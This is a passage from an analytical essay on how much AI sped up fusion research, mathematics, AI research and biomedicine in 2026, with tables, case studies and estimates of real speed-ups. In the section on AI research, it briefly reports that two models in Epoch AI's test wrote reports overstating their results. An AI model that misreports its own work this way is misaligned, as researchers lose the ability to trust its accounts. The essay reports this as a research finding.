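| Work | Date in 2026 | Symmetry that remains | AI models used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Serrano and colleagues | September | 1/N of a turn about the vertical axis, for large N | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5; later GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 for checking |
| Landreman | September | Half-turns about the vertical axis and a horizontal one | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
| Issan and colleagues | October | Half-turn about the vertical axis | Gemini 4 |
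| Issan and colleagues | November | 1/N of a turn about the vertical axis, and half-turns about a horizontal one | Gemini 4 |
| de Lacy and Sato | November | None | GPT-6 Astra Ultra |

Five papers in about seven weeks is fast for a question that had been open for 59 years, but it is unclear how much of the speed came from AI. Once the first counterexample was out, everyone knew the search was worthwhile, and the later groups could start from Landreman's formulas. None of them tried to solve the same problem without AI for comparison.

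### What stellarator designers gain

The main practical benefit is a set of exact answers for testing software. A programmer can give an equilibrium code the outer surface and pressure of one of these plasmas, let it calculate the field inside, and compare the result with the formula. Landreman did this and found that the results from existing codes matched the formula.

The later solutions test parts of the codes that Landreman's can't. Designers usually assume that a stellarator looks the same after a half-turn about a horizontal axis, which halves the number of unknowns. The October solutions lack this symmetry, so they test the code that handles the other half of the unknowns. For one family of the November solutions, Issan and colleagues also calculated the matching magnetic field just outside the plasma, which can be used to test codes that calculate where the plasma's edge will be.

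But a reactor needs more than an exact equilibrium. An equilibrium can be unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. Issan and colleagues prove that all their November solutions are unstable, because the plasma can release energy when neighbouring bundles of field lines swap places. Even a stable equilibrium can leak fast particles. One way to prevent this is quasisymmetry, in which the strength of the field has a symmetry that its shape lacks. Landreman lists exact quasisymmetric equilibria among the open questions. The formulas also don't cover how to make coils for these fields, or what to do about heat, neutrons and tritium.

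Stellarator designers now know for certain that smooth, strongly asymmetric equilibria exist, and they have better tests for software that already worked well. This alone seems unlikely to lead to a power plant much sooner.

### Controlling plasmas

AI has a longer record in plasma control, where it has to work on a real machine. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) reported training a neural network to control the magnetic coils of EPFL's TCV tokamak. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator and then ran on the machine. It adjusted 19 coils 10,000 times a second, a job that normally takes several controllers designed by hand. It held plasmas in a range of shapes, and in one experiment held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

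This was more convenient for engineers, who could specify the plasma shape they wanted and have the network find a way to produce it. Training was slow at first, but in a follow-up the next year, DeepMind cut the time needed to learn a new task by a factor of at least three and, in simulations, made the plasma shape up to 65 percent more accurate.

Princeton researchers have focused on instabilities. One of the most troublesome is the tearing mode, in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin to form islands that leak heat. It can also end the plasma. The US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* describes work, published in *Nature* in 2024, in which an AI controller learned to avoid tearing modes in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego.

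Most such controllers were one-off demonstrations. A team from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory has since built a common system for them, called PACMAN (Prediction and Control Using Machine Learning). *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes its design. Measurements of the plasma go to AI models, the models' predictions go to controllers, and the controllers' decisions go to the heaters, gas valves and magnets. Models can't exchange information with one another, and neither can controllers. This prevents some conflicts and should eventually let them all run in parallel. If an essential measurement is missing, the models that need it don't run.

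The team tried PACMAN in five experiments on DIII-D:

- One controller aimed for plasmas that keep their current going without the transformer that normally drives it, which a tokamak would need in order to run continuously.
- A predictor gave warning of sudden bursts of energy from the plasma's edge.
- Another controller detected and adjusted waves that fast particles drive in the plasma.
- A fourth system steered conditions such as density and rotation by calculating ahead of time how the plasma would respond.
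- The last predicted tearing modes and tried to prevent them.

A control cycle, from measurement to command, typically takes about 20 milliseconds, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). In one experiment, a model predicted a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds ahead, enough time for roughly ten cycles. Conventional controllers can detect a tearing mode only after it has started. Hiro Farre Kaga, a graduate student on the project, told Nuclear News that machine learning is the only way to model the plasma within milliseconds.

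No human operator could react this quickly, so PACMAN is a clear case in which faster "thinking" does something useful that slower thinking can't. It could also save machine time, because an instability that ruins a plasma often ruins the experiment too. However, we can't infer from 200 milliseconds of warning how many experiments it saves. That would require comparing how many runs a team needs to reach the same goal with and without PACMAN.

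It is also unclear how well these controllers will transfer to a power plant. DIII-D has produced many thousands of plasmas for models to learn from, and its engineers can tolerate some failures. No tokamak has yet produced a burning plasma, so there are no tokamak data on how one behaves. A controller for the first tokamak to produce one will have to learn mostly from simulations, and their accuracy will limit its performance.

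### Simulators and design tools

The usual way to speed up a simulation with AI is to run the slow program many times and train a neural network to approximate its results. The network then produces results for new inputs almost instantly, as long as those inputs are similar enough to the ones it was trained on.

SPARC's designers, for example, need to know which parts of the armour lie in the magnetic "shadow" of others, because the exposed parts take most of the exhaust heat. In 2025, researchers from CFS, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Oak Ridge National Laboratory described HEAT-ML, a network that cuts this calculation from about 30 minutes to a few milliseconds.

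That is a speed-up of several hundred thousand times, but the practical saving is smaller because the network had to learn from about 1,000 runs of the slow program. If designers wanted to check 10,000 cases one after another, the slow program would take about 208 days. The training runs would take about 21 days and the network would then check all the cases in about a minute or less, so the whole job would go about ten times as fast. Running the slow program on many computers at once would reduce the number of days saved, and if the armour's manufacturer is causing the delay, the network would save no time.

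CFS also has a partnership with Google DeepMind, announced in October 2025. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reports that CFS uses Google's open-source plasma simulator under the agreement. The simulator, TORAX, calculates how heat, particles and current spread through a tokamak's plasma. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s DeepMind and CFS are building an AI plasma control system* (2025) adds that DeepMind wants to simulate SPARC's plasma to work out how to control it. This could spare operators from spending some of SPARC's first months finding good settings by experiment.

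Google has a financial interest in the outcome. CFS says Google has increased its investment in the company and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from the first ARC power plant.

Proxima Fusion, a German stellarator company, uses AI agents for engineering. Google Cloud's customer story *Proxima Fusion* describes agents that run physics simulations around the clock while a separate agent reviews their actions. The simulation agents also look for gaps in the company's records of past simulations. Stellarators should benefit more from such agents than tokamaks do, because stellarator designers have so many possible coil shapes to compare. But the customer story is advertising, and running simulations around the clock doesn't necessarily lead to a better design.

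### The heating power needed for H-mode

Like the work on Grad's conjecture, EPFL's 2026 model of when a plasma enters H-mode, the state in which it holds heat better, answers a theoretical question that had been open for decades. The H-mode question matters much more directly to people who build machines, because engineers have to choose a tokamak's heating system years before its first plasma. If they install too little power, the machine may never reach H-mode, and installing too much wastes money and space.

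Lee reports that the physicists published their method of predicting the necessary power in *Physical Review Letters*. The EPFL release, SciTechDaily's *Physicists Crack a 44-Year-Old Nuclear Fusion Mystery* (2026), presents the method as a way to predict how much heating future machines will need. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the work, so it can't be counted as an achievement of AI or as proof that physicists managed without it.

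The two results also differ in how they can be checked. A computer can verify a proof about an idealized plasma the day it is finished, but a model of real plasma has to agree with measurements, and the most important measurements will come from machines larger or hotter than today's. Even if an AI had produced the EPFL model in an afternoon, engineers would still have to wait for SPARC or ITER to learn whether it is accurate for those machines.

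### Has AI shortened a machine's schedule?

As one would expect, none of the papers on Grad's conjecture measured an effect on building or operating a machine. The published gains in control and simulation are on individual tasks, such as a 200-millisecond warning or a calculation that takes milliseconds instead of half an hour. Companies may have better figures for whole projects, since they know how long their design work used to take.

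SPARC is a poor test so far of whether AI speeds up fusion research, because CFS was already well into construction when it announced the DeepMind partnership. The machine's two-year delay shows that good plasma simulation tools can't quickly make up for construction delays. The delay isn't evidence that the AI tools failed, because the project might have slipped further without them.

AI has probably saved fusion researchers a good deal of working time. This is most likely to shorten the schedule in the period after a machine first switches on, when operators are learning to run it. TFTR and JET both took about a decade to get from their first plasmas to their best results, although some of that time went on upgrades and preparing to use tritium. If SPARC reaches its predicted performance within a year or two of starting, AI control and simulation may be part of the reason. Their contribution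 would be hard to measure, because SPARC also has stronger magnets and draws on 40 more years of plasma physics.

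## What AI has done in other sciences

If building and testing hold fusion back, AI should have achieved most in fields that need little of either. That is roughly what happened in 2026. AI settled problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for 27, 87 and 167 years. Research on AI itself, which needs experiments on computers, seems to have sped up much less. In biology and medicine, AI has made a few steps almost instant, but doctors still have to follow patients for months or years to learn whether a drug works.

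### Three famous problems

| Problem | Posed | Settled | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | October 2026 | Models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | Claude and a mathematician proved it after about six weeks of work |

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July. The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number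 everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the first.

A counterexample like this is easy to check: calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output is enough, because a map that sends two inputs to one output has no inverse. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, told Fortune (2026) that the check in Lean was already finished when he woke up. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in July that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample, so the model probably needed more than fast trial and error.

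The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. There are n switches and a list of rules, such as "switch 1 is on, switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on", and the question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With n switches there are 2^n settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. Researchers had found shortcuts, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. The new algorithm from OpenAI needs only about

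steps = 2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) however small c is.

OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, with a Lean proof. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input. Two separate successes within weeks make it less likely that either was a fluke, though both models had presumably learned from the same published research.

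The result is a major advance in theory, but it has no practical use yet and hasn't helped anyone schedule flights or design chips faster. Even if the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the fraction would still be 1 for 65,536 switches, and it would fall to a half only at about 10⁷⁷ switches. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the real algorithm is worse, and tries every setting for any puzzle that could fit in a computer's memory.

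The Riemann hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Claude failed to prove it but improved a related result. About 60 copies of the model worked together for a day and a half to do this, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Scientific American wrote at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Alpöge announced a proof three months later.

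Alpöge had wanted to work on the Riemann hypothesis since his student days, and he steered Claude through much of the search. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline in the statement runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a result he built on, to 16 November. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a very able mathematician and an AI can do together than of what the AI could have done alone.

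In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid's speed to become infinite. Its agents took 88 hours, but Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* that they followed earlier human research. Counting only those hours would overestimate how much faster AI is than people.

### What past failure shows about difficulty

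The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came much earlier than experts and forecasters had expected. A week before it was announced, forecasters expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The proof came only six months after a language model first settled a fairly well-known problem.

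Part of the mistake may have been to treat a long record of failure as a sign of great difficulty. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) records that William Gasarch, a computer scientist, wrote about two years earlier that one reason to believe conjectures related to 3-SAT was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. He added that this was not mathematical evidence. If the people who tried all had similar abilities and training, their failures reveal little about how well a more capable mind would do.

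This is some of the best evidence for the view that hard problems stay unsolved because people aren't clever enough. It weakens the argument that a problem must be extremely hard because gifted physicists have worked on it for 70 years without solving it. But it doesn't apply directly to fusion, since much of fusion's delay came from funding and construction.

The famous successes also give too favourable a picture of how often AI succeeds. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with 372 groups of results. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), it had given its model about 4,000 problems. The success rate was therefore about 9 percent. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimated that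 each result took roughly three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. But he also noted that none of the results helps settle whether P equals NP, the field's central question. The success rate alone can't show whether the unsolved 91 percent of the problems need only a somewhat better model or are far harder.

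### Checking a proof and understanding it

Anyone who finds a proof still has to convince other people that it is right, which used to be slow. Anthropic estimates that understanding a new result well enough to trust it can take months or years. Alpöge's proof would have been extremely hard to check by hand, because he released it as 17 million lines of Lean with no written paper.

It took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four steps:

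- Experts had already confirmed that the library's formal statement of the hypothesis was correct.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Five days after the announcement, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed every check.

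AI is also making it quicker to translate existing proofs into Lean. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job people had expected to take years. The earlier estimate that AI could speed up pure mathematics at most tenfold assumed that only the thinking gets faster, but here AI sped up the checking too, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

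Understanding these results takes longer. Rubinstein, a number theorist, has written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, but the guide still relies on 13 statements it doesn't prove. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the main ideas to take years. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped pose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, called the first version of OpenAI's refutation completely unreadable. Impagliazzo and his colleagues plan to hold a meeting about the refutation in 2027.

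Readable versions may come sooner than that. Two researchers posted simpler refutations within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. Mathematicians can also use a theorem before they know how to prove it by hand, so slow understanding doesn't delay the answer.

### Research on AI itself

AI research is a useful middle case because its experiments are slow and expensive but run almost entirely on computers. AI researchers also have the best access to AI.

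In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

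Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if most of the speed-up came after the data for the October report, or if AI contributed a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed. But the October finding probably deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it came with measurements and the head of a company has reasons to emphasise its momentum.

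Two experiments tested whether AI can do the more creative parts of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could invent one.

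*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to establish how often agents fail. As in Epoch AI's result, though, the models could run experiments but had more trouble deciding which ones were worth running or what the results meant.

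Claude Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample, so its poor score in Epoch AI's test is hard to attribute to a general lack of ability. One possible reason for the difference is that feedback is easier to get in mathematics. A mathematical idea can fail in seconds, so a model can discard hundreds in a day, whereas each test of a training method uses part of a limited budget. Another possible reason is that models have had far more practice at problems with definite answers.

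### Protein structures

Biology has the best example of AI replacing a slow experiment. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

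AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had collected over roughly 50 years. With those data, better analysis could answer an enormous number of new questions without new experiments. This supports both Kelly's point that the data had to come first and Yudkowsky and Soares's point that existing data can contain far more answers than people have extracted. Fusion has no comparable collection of measurements from working reactors.

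AlphaFold's effect on later research has been real but much smaller than the speed-up in prediction. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind publicised in 2025, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Clinical papers were about twice as likely to cite research that built on AlphaFold. The scientists who adopted it early may have been unusually productive anyway, which could explain some of the 40 percent. Counting structures may also miss the main benefit, because a biologist with a good prediction can often skip the experiment and study something else.

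### AI-designed drugs

Drug companies have used AI to shorten the early stages of drug development. In 2020 Exscientia and its partner Sumitomo announced a drug whose exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with a typical 4.5 years. They dropped it after the first phase of trials.

If a drug normally takes 12 years to develop, including 4.5 years of early research, cutting that research to one year brings the total down to 8.5 years. The drug then arrives about 1.4 times as fast. The other 7.5 years go to safety tests, finding and following patients, and approval.

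Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, has gone further. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and says it had a candidate in about 18 months. The first volunteers took the drug in late 2021. The main results of a phase 2a trial, which tests safety and looks for early signs of benefit, came three years later. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit.

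Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, shows how long the later stages of drug development take. Its designers used both physics simulations and machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Takeda started phase 3 trials, the large final tests before approval, in late 2023 and announced in December 2025 that they had succeeded. Two years is not unusual for such trials.

AI could save more time by picking drugs that work than by designing them faster, since most drugs fail in trials after years of work. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded in completed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug helps patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

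If those rates hold, a drug's chance of passing all its trials would roughly double, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. That would be a valuable reversal after the long decline in drug productivity, but ten molecules are far too few to be confident about the phase 2 rate. The pattern makes sense because a molecule's safety depends largely on its chemistry, while its benefit depends on how well researchers understand the disease.

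Unlike mathematical results, these results are also out of date. A drug that finished phase 2 in 2024 was designed with AI from about 2020. Drugs designed with help from 2026 models won't have comparable results until around 2030, so it is too early to tell how much the strongest AI helps in medicine.

### More papers and narrower topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers from across science. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered an almost 5 percent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

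The threefold difference doesn't measure AI's effect on a typical scientist, because people who adopt AI also tend to have more money, more data and larger teams. The narrowing is more plausibly an effect of AI, which works best where data are already plentiful and so draws researchers towards established questions. If so, AI could speed up work on known problems while slowing the search for new ones. This should be less of a concern in fusion than in most fields, because fusion researchers have a fixed target, but AI might still lead them to neglect reactor types with few past experiments.

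Language models have made papers easier to write. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scientists posted between about a third and 60 percent more papers, depending on the website, after they started writing with these models. Polished writing also stopped being a good sign of a paper's quality. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's fear of more papers without more progress.

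Randomized trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI, and so far their results are less impressive. In 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. A follow-up in 2026 suggested that AI had begun to save time, but with wide margins of error, partly because some programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without it.

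*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory, randomly assigning 153 beginners to work for eight weeks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group completed all the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps. A lack of practical skill seems to have limited the beginners more than a lack of information did. However, both trials used models from 2025, and experienced scientists might gain more from AI.

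A much-cited 2024 study by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported large gains from AI in a materials laboratory, but the university disowned the study in 2025.

### Do the bottleneck models fit?

Jones's formula from the bottleneck models can reproduce several of these results. With θ at −1, if a task that took up 15 percent of the budget became perfect and free, progress would be 1.4 times as fast, which matches the 40 percent gain among AlphaFold's users. If the 12 percent of code changes that Google DeepMind's AI made without people accounted for 12 percent of its research costs, progress could be at most about 1.3 times as fast. A gain of that size could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in progress.

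These matches only weakly support the model, because it is easy to find a task share that fits after seeing the result. A proper test would estimate the shares first. Drug development comes closest to such a test, because companies knew how long trials took before they had AI, and trials are still the slow part.

Mathematics fits the models only if AI can do nearly all the tasks. This should surprise people who expected one hard step, such as finding the key idea or checking the proof, to keep the whole field slow. It should also surprise anyone who expected the steady progress Chollet described to continue, since decades of growth in the number of mathematicians had produced nothing like the progress of October 2026.

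The results from AI research should surprise the other side more. Yudkowsky said after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. Training methods can be tested this way, on computers, yet Google DeepMind measured no significant speed-up and Claude Fable 5 achieved almost none of the human method's gain. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that these findings are about models from before November 2026. If the next models still do poorly at such tasks while proving many theorems, the cost of each test probably matters more than he expects, and a test in fusion costs far more than a test in AI.
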